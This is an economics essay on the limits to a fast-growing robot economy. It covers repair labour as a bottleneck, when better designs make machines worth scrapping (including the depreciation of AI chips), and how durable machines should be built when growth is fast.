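Spare parts have to be installed, and today human mechanics do nearly all of that work. The doubling times above were calculated using the cost of a robot for repair work, which makes sense only if robots can do it. If they can't, the number of mechanics limits how many machines an economy can keep running, however quickly it builds new ones.

### Why repair is harder than assembly

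On an assembly line, a robot presses an identical new conveyor bearing into an identical clean housing every half-minute, and a tray holds each part in the same place. The mechanic who replaces that bearing five years later starts with only a symptom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, an official American guide to these jobs, gives the example of a vibrating machine. The mechanic has to decide whether worn belts, weak motor bearings or something else is causing the vibration, then take the machine apart, replace the part and run a test batch. After five years of use, a guard may be bent, a bolt rusted in place and the old bearing stuck to its shaft. Vault's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics*, a career guide, adds that the equipment is often greasy and that mechanics work in cramped positions or on high ladders to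 reach it.

An assembly robot also repays its set-up cost much sooner than a repair robot. If engineers spend $200,000 teaching a robot to press in bearings and it presses in half a million, the teaching costs 40 cents a bearing. The same sum spent on a repair that comes up twenty times a year works out at $2,000 a repair over five years. A general-purpose robot that could learn a job from a few demonstrations would avoid most of the set-up cost, so progress in repair probably depends more on AI than progress in assembly did.

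A repair also has to succeed at every step. If a repair takes twenty steps and a robot manages each one 99 per cent of the time, the robot finishes only 82 per cent of such repairs without help.

Some of these difficulties would shrink in a large fleet of identical robots. A fault that each robot has once a century would occur 10,000 times a year in a fleet of a million, often enough for engineers to train one robot to fix it and copy the skill to the rest. Engineers could also design machines with bolts that a robot can reach. Loosening a rusted bolt is harder for AI than diagnosis, which may turn out to be the easiest part of a repair because it relies on manuals, sensor readings and records of past faults.

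### Mechanics and assemblers in the job statistics

Task-based studies estimate how far machines could take over an occupation from the tasks or abilities it requires. In the best-known one, *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 97 per cent chance that computer-controlled equipment could do the job of team assemblers, and a 67 per cent chance for industrial machinery mechanics. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to rate the other 632 from nine job traits, including work in cramped spaces and awkward positions. The gap between the two jobs therefore partly reflects a judgement, now more than a decade old, about which work is hard to automate.

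Newer ratings are less useful here. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combined five studies into a four-level rating for each occupation. Most of these studies cover what language models could do or what people already use them for, and the three theoretical ones assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier. A language model can help a mechanic read a manual but can't loosen a bolt, so a mechanic's rating doesn't show what a robot could do. All five studies also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, so the ratings don't account for repairs that fail because one step in twenty fails.

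Employment records are a rough check on these judgements. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, an official survey, counted 212,770 industrial machinery mechanics in the United States. By the early 2020s the Bureau of Labor Statistics count had nearly doubled to 412,650, though total factory employment had fallen from about 14 million to under 13 million. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how jobs are classified and divided. The newer definition adds dismantling and moving machinery, formerly millwrights' work, and mechanics have taken over simple jobs from lower-skilled maintenance workers. Even so, automating factories seems so far to have increased the demand for people who repair them.

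The official projections continue this pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of mechanics to rise by 16 per cent between 2024 and 2034, from 439,600 to 510,300, and attributes this to the spread of automated machinery. It expects the number of engine and machine assemblers to fall by 22 per cent and aircraft assemblers by 15 per cent, according to Manufacturers Alliance's *Headliner Impacts*, a trade association's summary of the same projections. Mechanics are projected to gain 41,200 jobs in manufacturing, more than any other occupation, according to the Bureau's *Producing the goods of the future* (2026), although total manufacturing employment barely changes.

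In its latest *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs in installation, maintenance and repair will grow by 5.4 per cent from 2025 to 2035, while production jobs shrink by 0.4 per cent. But the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress were much faster. The projections therefore can't be evidence that machines will go on needing people to repair them, because they are based on that assumption.

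### What robots have done so far

Robots are already good at inspection. Four-legged robots from companies such as Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics walk set routes through industrial plants, reading gauges and looking for hot spots. Pipeline operators send devices called pigs through their pipes to measure corrosion. Human crews usually fix the faults these machines find.

Robots that replace parts mostly do so where engineers have prepared the machine for them. Robotic arms have fetched and loaded tape cartridges in data centres since the 1980s, but every cartridge has the same shape and its own slot. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video of its Walker S2 humanoid changing its own battery in about three minutes at a purpose-built station. The video doesn't show how often the swap fails. Rolls-Royce and the University of Nottingham have developed a slender tool that enters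 a jet engine through an inspection port and grinds nicked blades smooth. The airline doesn't have to remove the engine, but a specialist controls the tool remotely.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University, is the most literal case of robots repairing robots. Its robots are built from bar-shaped modules that weigh 280 grams each and stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end swivels freely, so two bars can join at almost any angle without precise alignment. Six loose bars crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which merged and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a gentle slope. In other trials, a robot replaced a dead bar with a working one, and one robot helped other bars to assemble.

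An operator still controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-written sequence of movements. Wyder and colleagues also built the course, including a ledge and an obstacle that helped the flat shape fold. The bars arrived as finished modules with motors and charged batteries, so the robots replaced parts but didn't make or mend any. Size is also limited because a structure's weight grows faster than its magnets' grip, and joints where more than four bar ends meet are prone to fail. The experiments show that a robot can swap a part without tools if the connector is suitable, but they didn't test the steps that make factory repair difficult, such as finding the fault and removing a stuck part.

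### The ceiling set by human mechanics

If robots could do every factory job except repair, people would still have to maintain the plant. Half of America's 538,300 machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights work in manufacturing. Forethought puts manufacturing capital at $5.4 trillion, or about $20 million for each of those workers. The true figure is lower, because electricians and outside contractors also do repairs.

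If that ratio stayed fixed, the stock could grow only as fast as the number of mechanics. That number is projected to grow 13 per cent in a decade, and at that rate the stock would double in 57 years. Retraining would allow faster growth for a while. If robots took over all the other jobs and all 12.8 million American factory workers became mechanics, they could maintain 48 times today's stock. That is 5.6 doublings, which would take a little over ten years if the stock doubled every 1.87 years. After that, the stock could grow only as fast as the workforce, and American employment is officially projected to grow 3.5 per cent over a decade.

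Training could become the limit sooner. Mechanics typically need more than a year of on-the-job training, and if their number doubled every year, half of them would always have less than a year's experience.

For humanoids, an analyst has to assume how many robots one technician can look after. A technician who works 2,000 hours a year can cover

robots per technician = 2,000 ÷ (repairs per robot per year × hours per repair)

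The next table assumes that each repair takes four hours, that robots run round the clock, and that all 538,300 American mechanics repair only robots. The last column also assumes that the fleet starts at a million robots and doubles every year.

| A robot needs repair every | Robots per technician | Largest fleet | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 10 | 5 million | 2.4 |
| 1,000 hours | 57 | 31 million | 4.9 |
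| 10,000 hours | 570 | 307 million | 8.3 |

Making robots ten times as reliable therefore delays the ceiling by only 3.3 doublings of the fleet, and so does having robots do 90 per cent of the repair hours. Having them do 99 per cent would delay it by 6.6 doublings. For the fleet to keep growing beyond that, the human hours each robot needs would have to halve with every doubling.

The last few per cent of the work may need more people than this suggests, because they may be hard to share between sites. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee argues that for many tasks a robot can do 99 per cent of the work but a person has to be on the spot for the rest, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time workers. If 100,000 sites each needed someone on duty, that would take about 440,000 people, about as many as the United States has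 industrial machinery mechanics, even if each site needed a person to do a repair only once a month. A robot economy could reduce this number by building fewer, larger sites.

### Ways around the ceiling and what they cost

Cotra suggests that AI systems could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. It would remove most of the training delay, because the AI would diagnose the fault and the worker would do the manual work. The number of available workers would still set a ceiling, but a higher one. If a tenth of America's 170 million workers did repairs, there would be about 32 times as many repair workers as now, or five more doublings. The main burden on the robot economy would be making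 goods for these workers. If a guided novice takes twice as long as a mechanic and earns the median American wage of $49,500, maintaining a $30,000 robot costs 5.8 per cent of its price a year, compared with 3.7 per cent with a trained mechanic.

Engineers could also build robots from modules that another robot can swap whole, and send faulty modules to a central workshop. Machines there can clean each module and hold it in a fixture, which makes repair more like assembly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes this for data centres in orbit, which technicians can't easily visit. The robots would have standard joints, cameras, controllers and hands. Fixed arms would repair mobile robots, mobile robots would carry parts to the arms, and each work area would keep at least one complete spare robot. People would step in only after everything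 else had failed.

This design, which nobody has yet built, includes a calculation of how far extra robots help. If four robots each work 95 per cent of the time, fail independently, and any two are enough, the group is out of action only 0.05 per cent of the time, or about four hours a year. But according to the proposal, shared software, rails or power could stop all of them together. If such a fault lasted 1 per cent of the year, it would add 88 hours.

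Module swapping takes more extra production than guided labour because it needs spares. Suppose a robot fails every 1,000 hours, each failure disables a $1,500 module, and the workshop restores nine modules in ten within two weeks. Replacing the scrapped modules costs $1,300 per robot per year, or 4.4 per cent of the robot's price. The modules away for repair add 1.7 per cent to the cost of the fleet, and keeping one spare robot for every ten adds another 10 per cent. If a person still has to spend half an hour on each module, a technician can look after about 460 robots instead of 57.

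Owners could instead scrap robots that break down. The table compares the yearly cost for the same $30,000 robot, leaving out ordinary spare parts.

| Who or what deals with a fault | Yearly cost per robot | Share of price | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mechanic | $1,100 | 3.7% | 57 |
| Novice with AI guidance | $1,700 | 5.8% | 29 |
| Module swap, with half an hour of human work | $1,450, plus spares | 4.8%, plus 12% once | 460 |
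| Scrapping after every fault | $263,000 | 876% | No limit |
| Robots fix 99 faults in 100, owner scraps the rest | $2,600 | 8.8% | No limit |

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, scrapping robots after every fault would mean replacing each one almost nine times a year. That would take 12 per cent of output, less than the economy spends on machinery, because the robots in service are worth only about 1.4 per cent of a year's output. At $300,000 a robot, it would take more than the whole of output. Scrapping only the one faulty robot in a hundred that other robots can't mend would take about 0.1 per cent of output with cheap robots and 1.2 per cent with $300,000 ones. How durable to make robots that owners plan to scrap is a separate choice.

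So for cheap robots, the ceiling could rise. To avoid scrapping a new $30,000 robot that needs four hours of work, an owner would pay a mechanic up to $7,500 an hour, compared with about $30 now. At that price, many people would learn the trade and engineers would work hard to make robots easier to repair.

These remedies help much less with presses, furnaces and power stations, which make up far more of the stock. A factory can't scrap a $300,000 machine tool whenever it breaks down, and many faults are in the frame, pipework or wiring, which robots can't unplug and carry away. Growth therefore depends more on whether robots can repair this equipment than on whether they can repair one another.

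Chip factories are a hard case. Lee, who says he doesn't know the industry well, suspects that most routine work in them is already automatic and that people stay on the night shift because machines sometimes need fixing. He says much of the knowledge about particular machines exists only in the heads of the people who run them. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on such valuable work, and that more capable systems could study the textbooks, do a task badly at first and improve by trial and error. Some chipmaking machines cost more than $100 million, so robots would probably have to learn on simulated or retired ones first.

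## Deciding when better designs make machines worth scrapping

Official depreciation rates combine wear with obsolescence, but the two affect growth differently.

Personal computers are a clear case of obsolescence. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, compared the second-hand prices of 1,170 Compaq and Gateway models with their prices when new. Within two years a computer's price fell to a third of its original level, although it could still do the same calculations. Most of the fall came from new computers getting cheaper. The next largest cause was that changes in software and networks made old machines less useful. After allowing for both, they found that ageing itself had almost no effect. Their data leave out computers that owners threw away. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, which uses the same price data but allows for scrapping, estimates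 that a computer loses about half of its remaining value each year.

### Counting machines or counting their value

In a vintage-capital model, each generation of machines embodies the technology of the year it was built. The economist Robert Solow developed the standard version in 1960. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, write it as

dK/dt = qI − δK

*K* is the amount of work the stock of machines can do, *I* is the output spent on new machines, *q* is the capacity that each unit of that output adds, and δ is the share of capacity that wear removes each year. Better designs raise *q*, which lowers the price of old machines but not the amount of work they can do.

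Suppose a stock of robots builds 0.7 of its own capacity a year and wear removes 0.1. Capacity then grows at 0.6 a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in 14 months. If better designs also double the capacity a dollar buys every four years, each robot loses about a further 17 per cent of its value a year. Subtracting this loss as well gives a doubling time of 19 months for the stock's value, but its capacity still doubles in 14. If the capacity a dollar buys doubled every year, the same method would show the stock shrinking by 9 per cent a year while its capacity rose by 82 per cent.

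Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used a model of this kind to separate progress in machines from other progress in the American economy. Using the same approach, Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate that equipment became about 4 per cent a year cheaper relative to consumer goods after the Second World War, and assume that physical wear is 12.4 per cent a year. At these rates, equipment would lose about 16 per cent of its value each year, with a quarter of that loss due to obsolescence.

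But the 12.4 per cent comes from the national accounts, and Whelan points out in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* that official rates for equipment other than computers already include the effect of better designs. If so, wear is only about 8 per cent a year and obsolescence is a third of the total. The model in Jones and Liu's *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2022) doesn't settle the split, because its machines are used up as soon as they produce anything.

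If official depreciation rates for machinery include four percentage points of obsolescence, removing them lowers the average rate for a stock that is half buildings from 8 per cent to 6. In Forethought's factory calculation, that shortens the net doubling time by about a month, from 1.73 years to 1.65. The gross growth rate needn't change, because writing old machines down for obsolescence is the right way to measure a stock in terms of today's machines.

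### The scrapping rule

In Solow's model, no owner ever scraps a working machine, because it always earns something, though less each year as workers move to newer machines. Whelan makes the model more realistic by adding the yearly cost of running a computer, such as paying technical staff. The owner retires the computer when its earnings no longer cover that cost.

Whelan chose the support cost and the rate of wear that best matched second-hand prices. For mainframes, the best match was a yearly support cost of 17 per cent of the purchase price and no wear. The absence of wear is plausible, because IBM sold its machines with contracts to repair or replace worn equipment. Official statisticians had treated the price falls as lost capacity, so they undercounted working machines. Whelan estimates that the stock of mainframes in 1997 could do 72 per cent more work than the official figure implied,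 and the stock of storage devices 24 per cent more. Dividing output by the official stock of computers therefore gives a gross rate that is too high.

An old machine can also occupy space that a better one could use. Cooley, Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997), in *The replacement problem*, model a firm with a fixed number of plants, for example because land or managers are scarce. They prove that without such a limit the firm would never replace working equipment early. Competition would leave new equipment earning only enough to cover its cost, so scrapping the old equipment would lose its earnings with no gain in return. In American data they cite, plants made about a quarter of their investment over a 17-year period in a single year, which suggests that many replace much of their equipment at once.

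Together, the two ideas imply that an owner should keep a machine as long as the value of its output exceeds its running costs plus what its power, floor space and computing would earn in a new machine, net of the new machine's cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes a definition of obsolescence that covers a similar case, in which a new machine is more suitable because it saves an input that has become more expensive.

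If nothing is scarce, a machine's economic life is

D × log₂(earnings when new ÷ running costs)

where *D* is the number of years that new designs take to halve the price of the machine's work. A machine that earns 16 times its running costs when new therefore lasts four halvings, unless it wears out sooner.

### Robots with plenty of power, and without

Forethought suggests that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The range comes from Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year, compared with earlier forecasts of a 15 to 20 per cent annual fall.

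Suppose a $30,000 robot wears out after three years and costs $1,500 a year in electricity and repairs. Each new model does more work for the same price and running costs. The economy can grow at 0.6 a year, so investors expect that return from a robot. If power is plentiful, competition lowers a new robot's earnings until they just repay its price. Those earnings are about $42,000 a year if efficiency doubles every year, and $28,000 if it doubles every four years.

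Now suppose a site can't get more electricity, so competition can't drive a new robot's earnings there below $100,000. An old robot then has to earn enough to justify the power it uses. The table shows when the owner should scrap it, ignoring wear.

| Efficiency doubles every | Power plentiful | Power scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 8.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 4 years | 17 years | 2.7 years |

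With plentiful power, the robot wears out before it is worth scrapping, even at the fastest pace. With scarce power, the owner in every case scraps it before it wears out. At the fastest pace, this happens after 17 months, when the robot still earns $37,000 a year and costs only $1,500 to run.

Replacing robots every 17 months instead of every three years costs about $11,000 more a year for each robot the site can power, but it brings in about $21,000 more because the robots are newer on average. So early scrapping speeds growth here, despite the extra upkeep. The owner may not need to scrap the old robots if another site has spare power to run them.

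This result depends on new robots doing more work with the same electricity. Forethought's range is about cost, and a new robot that is only cheaper to build does no more work with a site's limited power, so the owner would keep the old one until it wore out. Good electric motors already turn most of their electricity into motion, so further savings would have to come from lighter limbs, better movement and more efficient computing. Work per kilowatt-hour therefore seems unlikely to keep doubling every year for long.

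### How long AI chips last

AI chips are a good test of the rule because they improve quickly and use a lot of power. Forethought estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Yet the large cloud companies have mostly lengthened the period over which they write off their servers. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog by an early Nvidia engineer, quotes a list from *The Economist*.

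| Company | Change in accounting life | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | 2023 |
| Amazon and Oracle | 5 to 6 years | 2024 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | 2025 |
| Amazon, some equipment | back to 5 years | 2025 |

Depreciating a $50,000 chip over six years instead of four lowers the annual charge from $12,500 to about $8,300, but doesn't change how long the chip works. Amazon said its return to a five-year schedule would cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1 per cent.

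Some investors think even five years is too long. Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, said that if Meta's AI chips last only two to three years, most of its profits are materially overstated. The investor Michael Burry called such accounting a common fraud, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the company's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation for free.

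These critics are mainly talking about what chips will earn, but a chip can lose most of its value and still be worth running. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, cost around $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. Smaller cloud firms were soon renting it out for $3.20 an hour, and later in 2025 for as little as $2.80. Rented continuously at $2.80, it would take two years to earn back its price. But if it uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, its power costs only 12 cents an hour. If rents halved every two years, they would take about nine years to fall to the cost of its power.

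The evidence that old chips stay in use comes mostly from companies that sell computing. In November 2025 the chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave said its A100 chips, a 2020 design, were fully booked, and that it had rented out some 2022 chips again at 95 per cent of the original price. A Google executive said that seven- and eight-year-old versions of its own chips were also fully used. Chips were scarce at the time, so these statements show that old chips are useful in a shortage but don't show what they would earn in a glut.

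Owners may also keep old chips longer because their data centres can't house the newest ones. According to DSHR's Blog, older data centres lack the power distribution and cooling that the newest systems need. Future generations of chips will probably fit the data centres that companies are building now. A new chip could then take an old one's place and power, so owners might scrap working chips much earlier.

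Machines can have short economic lives when power is their main running cost. Miners wrote off Bitcoin mining computers over five years, but one estimate put their economic life at 16 months. If electricity costs half of what a new machine earns, the machine becomes worthless once the price of its work halves.

### When the factory has to change too

Redesigning a robot can also make the equipment that builds it obsolete. When Ford dropped the Model T in 1927, the company needed about six months to start making the Model A in large numbers. A robot economy that redesigned its products every few months might seem to spend most of its time rebuilding factories.

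Suppose a plant with $100 million of capital adds $48 million of value a year, the ratio in Forethought's factory calculation. A redesign needs $5 million of new dies, molds and fixtures, and stops the plant for a month, which costs another $4 million. Frequent redesigns cost more, but infrequent ones leave the plant making an outdated robot. The best interval is roughly

√(2c ÷ r) years

where *c* is the cost of a redesign as a share of a year's output, here 0.19, and *r* is the yearly rate at which designs improve.

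| Robot efficiency doubles every | Redesign every | Share of output spent on redesign | Extra work from each new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 months | 25% | 68% |
| 4 years | 18 months | 12.5% | 30% |

After the first redesign, the plant produces 13 to 26 per cent more robot work, even after accounting for the changes. If every redesign stopped the plant for six months, as at Ford, redesigns would take between a quarter and almost half of its output, but it would still produce more than it would without them. An owner could skip a redesign if they expected it to add less output than it took.

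A fast-growing economy can also avoid much of this cost by building new plants for the new design while old ones keep making the old design. Existing factories can be worth converting too. Forethought expects robots to multiply faster early on because owners will switch existing factories to making robots.

The more serious drawback may be the time it takes to learn to use the new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study of 2,000 firms in which learning raised a plant's productivity by 15 per cent over its first 14 years. In their simulation, progress in equipment speeds up from 3.5 to 5 per cent a year, but output per worker takes about thirty years to catch up with its old trend. Without the learning effects, it catches up ten years sooner. They chose the speeds of learning and adoption instead of estimating them from data, and their learners are human. Robots could copy a skill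 as soon as one of them had learned it, but they would still need time on each new kind of machine to find out what goes wrong.

### What better designs add to the gross rate

The same improvements that make old machines obsolete also raise *a*, because each unit of output buys more capacity. Forethought's median estimate is that the stock of robots and other machines has to double three times for their cost to halve. If the cost of everything in the factory calculation halved, the gross rate would rise from 0.48 to 0.96. With depreciation still at eight points and maintenance at three, the doubling time would fall from 1.87 years to about ten months.

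Faster replacement can accompany faster growth, as it did with American computers in the 1990s. *Explaining the Investment Boom of the 1990s* (Tevlin and Whelan, 2000) found that firms were replacing worn-out and obsolete capital faster, largely because of computers. Whelan estimates that growth in the stock of computers added 0.82 percentage points a year to business output growth in 1996–98, up from 0.33 in 1990–95.

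The gain is much smaller if only robots improve. Binder's fastest-growing economy spends so little of its output on its cheap robots that halving their cost would add less than a percentage point to its growth rate. In Jones and Liu's model, a task's share of the economy shrinks as the machines that do it improve, so further improvement matters less. Forethought also warns that factories or infrastructure could hold back the whole stock if they improve more slowly than robots.

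## Choosing how durable to build the machines

A machine tool lasts 25 years partly because its maker paid for a heavy cast-iron bed and large bearings. Owners decide when to scrap a working machine, but its builders decide how long it could last, and they could choose a shorter life to make it cheaper. Macroeconomic models often ignore this choice, according to *Destructive Growth*, a theoretical paper that treats the makers of capital as sellers of durable goods. The choice changes both *a* and *d* in the growth equation.

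Fast growth favours cheaper, less durable machines. In an economy that doubles every year, a dollar of output today can become two dollars of machines by next year, so output that arrives next year is worth half as much as output today. The first year of a long-lived machine's work makes up half its value, and everything after the fifth year only 3 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, work after the fifth year makes up 72 per cent of a 30-year machine's value. Binder has discussed the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in an interview with Forethought.

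### How the best life falls as growth rises

The Swedish economist Gustaf Åkerman raised the problem of how durable to make machines in the 1920s, and Knut Wicksell analysed it mathematically in his lectures. Brems (1988), in *Capital Deepening and the Rate of Interest*, simulated their model and found that a lower interest rate always lengthens a machine's best useful life. In *Obsolescence*, Gylfason and Zoega conclude that the best life is the one at which the saving on future replacements equals the extra cost of better quality.

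To find that point, suppose a machine does the same work every year for *L* years and then stops, and that its price is proportional to L^ε. If the exponent ε is 0.43, for example, doubling the life adds 35 per cent to the price. In an economy growing at rate *g*, the machine's lifetime work is worth

(1 − e^(−gL)) / g

times one year's work. Adding a little to *L* raises the price by a proportion ε/L and the value of the work by a proportion g/(e^(gL) − 1). At the best life the two are equal, so

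ε = gL / (e^(gL) − 1)

The right-hand side depends only on *gL*, so for a given ε the best life is inversely proportional to the growth rate. If the best life for a machine is 30 years at 5 per cent interest, *gL* is 1.5 and ε is 0.43. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, *gL* must still be 1.5, so the best life is about 1.9 years. A machine built to last that long costs 30 per cent as much as the 30-year one.

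If every machine lasted 1.9 years, 22 per cent of all machines built would be replacements, compared with almost none if they lasted 30 years. Growth can still be faster with the shorter-lived machines, because each one costs so much less. An estimate that assumes shorter lives also has to assume lower prices, or it will count the extra replacements but not the savings.

Wicksell also thought that higher wages lead owners to choose longer-lived machines. Steedman (2013), in *Axing Wicksell's Durability Result*, shows that this conclusion fails without one of Wicksell's extreme assumptions, so cheap robot labour is not in itself a reason to expect short-lived machines. Cheap labour lowers the cost of replacing machines often, but also the cost of building them carefully and repairing them.

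### Why 1.9 years is too short

The rule gives absurd results if it is applied to the whole stock of machines. Suppose 30-year machines could multiply at 0.8 a year. Cheaper, shorter-lived machines would raise the growth rate, which would justify even cheaper ones. If ε stayed at 0.43 however short the lifetimes became, the process would settle on machines that lasted four months, in an economy that doubled every two months.

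The 5 per cent interest rate in the calculation is also doubtful. In a survey in the early 1990s, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that large American firms required a real return of about 12 per cent. If firms chose the 30-year life at that rate, making a machine last longer must cost much less than the 5 per cent rate implies, so building short-lived machines saves less.

Some costs don't fall when a machine is built to last for less time. Someone still has to transport, level and connect it, and some parts may have to be a certain size to work at all. The table shows how each of these changes affects the best machine life at a growth rate of 0.8. Savings are reductions in the machine's cost per unit of work, counting later work as worth less.

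| Assumption | Best life | Saving over a 30-year machine |
|---|---|---|
| Firms chose 30 years at 5% interest | 1.9 years | 61% |
| Firms chose 30 years at 12% | 4.5 years | 15% |
| 5% interest, and installation adds 10% of the 30-year price | 2.4 years | 53% |
| 5% interest, and function fixes half the price | 4.0 years | 39% |

The best machine life is well below 30 years in every row, but the saving varies fourfold. The saving could be smaller than in any row if several of the changes apply at once.

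### Binder's estimate

Binder works out the effect of durability on the whole economy in the third instalment of his calculation. His trade-off can be written as a yearly cost of capital per unit of output:

k(r/φ + δφ^α)

Here *k* is the capital that today's design needs for each unit of yearly output, δ is the depreciation rate, and *r* is the cost of tying up capital, which is close to the growth rate in a fast-growing economy. A redesign divides the capital needed by φ, but the thinner equipment wears out faster, and α sets how much faster.

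Nobody has measured α directly. Binder infers it by assuming that firms have already chosen the best design for an interest rate of about 5 per cent, which makes α equal to 0.05/δ. This gives an α of 1.5 for a building that lasts 30 years and about 0.4 for machinery that loses 13 per cent of its value a year.

Suppose a redesign makes a factory building about a tenth cheaper, so φ is 1.1. At a growth rate of 0.68, the cost of tying up capital falls from 68 cents to 62 cents a year per dollar of the original building, while depreciation rises from 3.3 cents to 3.8. The total falls by 8 per cent if firms chose today's design at 5 per cent interest, and by 7 per cent if they chose it at 12 per cent.

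With no limit on φ, the best building would need only about a third of the capital and would last just over two years. As in the simpler rule, life and growth are inversely related. Binder thinks this optimum is probably very unrealistic because it lies far outside the range of today's data.

He therefore caps φ separately for each kind of asset. Engineers size a foundation by the load on it and a power cable by the current it carries, whether they have to last two years or fifty. A cable with half the metal has twice the resistance, so it gives off twice as much heat at the same current and has less surface to lose it from. A furnace lining that is too thin lets the steel shell overheat. Power lines, aircraft and ships also have little room for savings. The caps are highest for broadcasting equipment, at 1.6, and computers, at 1.5.

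| Asset | Growth added by building to the caps |
|---|---|
| Four kinds of non-residential structure | 0.09 a year |
| Road vehicles and machinery | 0.05 a year |
| Everything else | about 0.03 a year |

These figures add up to about 0.17, which would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.85 a year. The full calculation gives just under 0.85, because construction delays reduce growth more when growth is faster. The doubling time falls from just over twelve months to just under ten.

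Binder says the caps are engineering estimates by Claude, an AI model, and are not based on measured data on compression. For each asset, Claude listed the main components, judged which ones had room for redesign and chose a single value. Binder regards the individual values as ballpark figures but trusts the total more, since most assets have a core that can't shrink much. However, the errors may not cancel out in the total, because a single AI model made all the estimates and they may be too high or too low together. If the true gain were half as large, the doubling time would be about eleven months.

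### Evidence from bearings and motors

Component catalogues give some idea of the extra cost of more durable parts. A standard ball bearing for a 25-millimetre shaft weighs about 130 grams, while a heavier one for the same shaft weighs about 230 grams and has a 58 per cent higher load rating. Bearing life rises with the cube of the load rating, so the heavier bearing lasts about four times as long under the same load. If price were proportional to weight, ε would be 0.42, almost exactly the value for the 30-year machine.

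Bearing prices usually rise more slowly than weight, because much of the cost is in grinding and inspection. If ε were 0.2, the best life at a growth rate of 0.8 would be 3.3 years. That figure leaves out the labour of changing the bearing, which favours a longer life. If replacing a $10 bearing means spending three hours taking a gearbox apart, it is worth buying a bearing that will outlast the gearbox.

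Motors are a less promising place to save. As a rule of thumb, each 10 degrees Celsius rise in temperature halves the life of the insulation on a motor's windings. Suppose the windings normally run 80 degrees hotter than the room and last ten years. Getting 10 per cent more torque from the motor takes 10 per cent more current and produces 21 per cent more heat, so the windings run about 17 degrees hotter and last about three years. At a growth rate of 0.8, the extra torque and shorter life together raise the value of the motor's lifetime work by only 1 per cent.

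Binder's curve for machinery implies that getting 10 per cent more work from each dollar of capital speeds up wear by only 14 per cent, while overworking the motor speeds it up more than threefold. So most of the savings he estimates would have to come from new designs rather than from running existing ones harder.

### Machines and buildings that people made to be temporary

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships during the Second World War, expecting them to last about five years. The yards welded the hulls, fitted a simple steam engine of an old design and took about six weeks per ship on average. Some hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two, because of brittle steel and poorly shaped hatch corners. Yet many of the ships carried cargo into the 1960s. Nobody built a more durable version alongside them, so we don't know how much extra durability would have cost, and much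 of the saving came from building thousands of ships to one design.

Germany's Jumo 004 jet engine is a more extreme case. Its makers were short of nickel, so they used steel coated with aluminium in many of the hot parts. The engine ran for 10 to 25 hours before it needed an overhaul, compared with about 180 for an early British jet engine. It took about 375 hours of labour to build, while the BMW 801, a piston engine used in German fighters of the same period, took about 1,400, partly because a jet engine has fewer parts. Fighters often didn't survive long enough to benefit from a more durable engine, and fast growth similarly reduces the value of a machine's later years.

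Temporary buildings can save time as well as money. In 2018 Tesla put up a large tent beside its California factory and had a car assembly line running in it within about three weeks. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a building that is ready three months sooner is worth over a fifth more. A tent still needs a flat floor and a power supply, and heavy presses would still need deep foundations. Temporary buildings may also outlast their planned lives. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology put up a timber laboratory in 1943, intending to pull it down after the war, but used it until the 1990s.

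Solar power may gain the most from shorter-lived equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy running on solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs would grow at 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 on today's mix of fuels. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, and today's panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them. Binder has since sketched a solar system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, that would last one year and produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. It has not been built, and it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at commercial scale.

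### What a dead machine returns

When a machine wears out, its owner can sell the metal or reuse the parts that still work. The prices below are rules of thumb from the relevant trades and vary widely with condition.

| What comes back | Price relative to new |
|---|---|
| Steel scrap | 40–50% of new steel |
| Copper scrap | 80–90% of new copper |
| Machine tool rebuilt on its old bed | 50–70% of a new machine |
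| Reconditioned industrial robot | 40–60% of a new robot |
| Remanufactured vehicle engine | 50–75% of a new engine |

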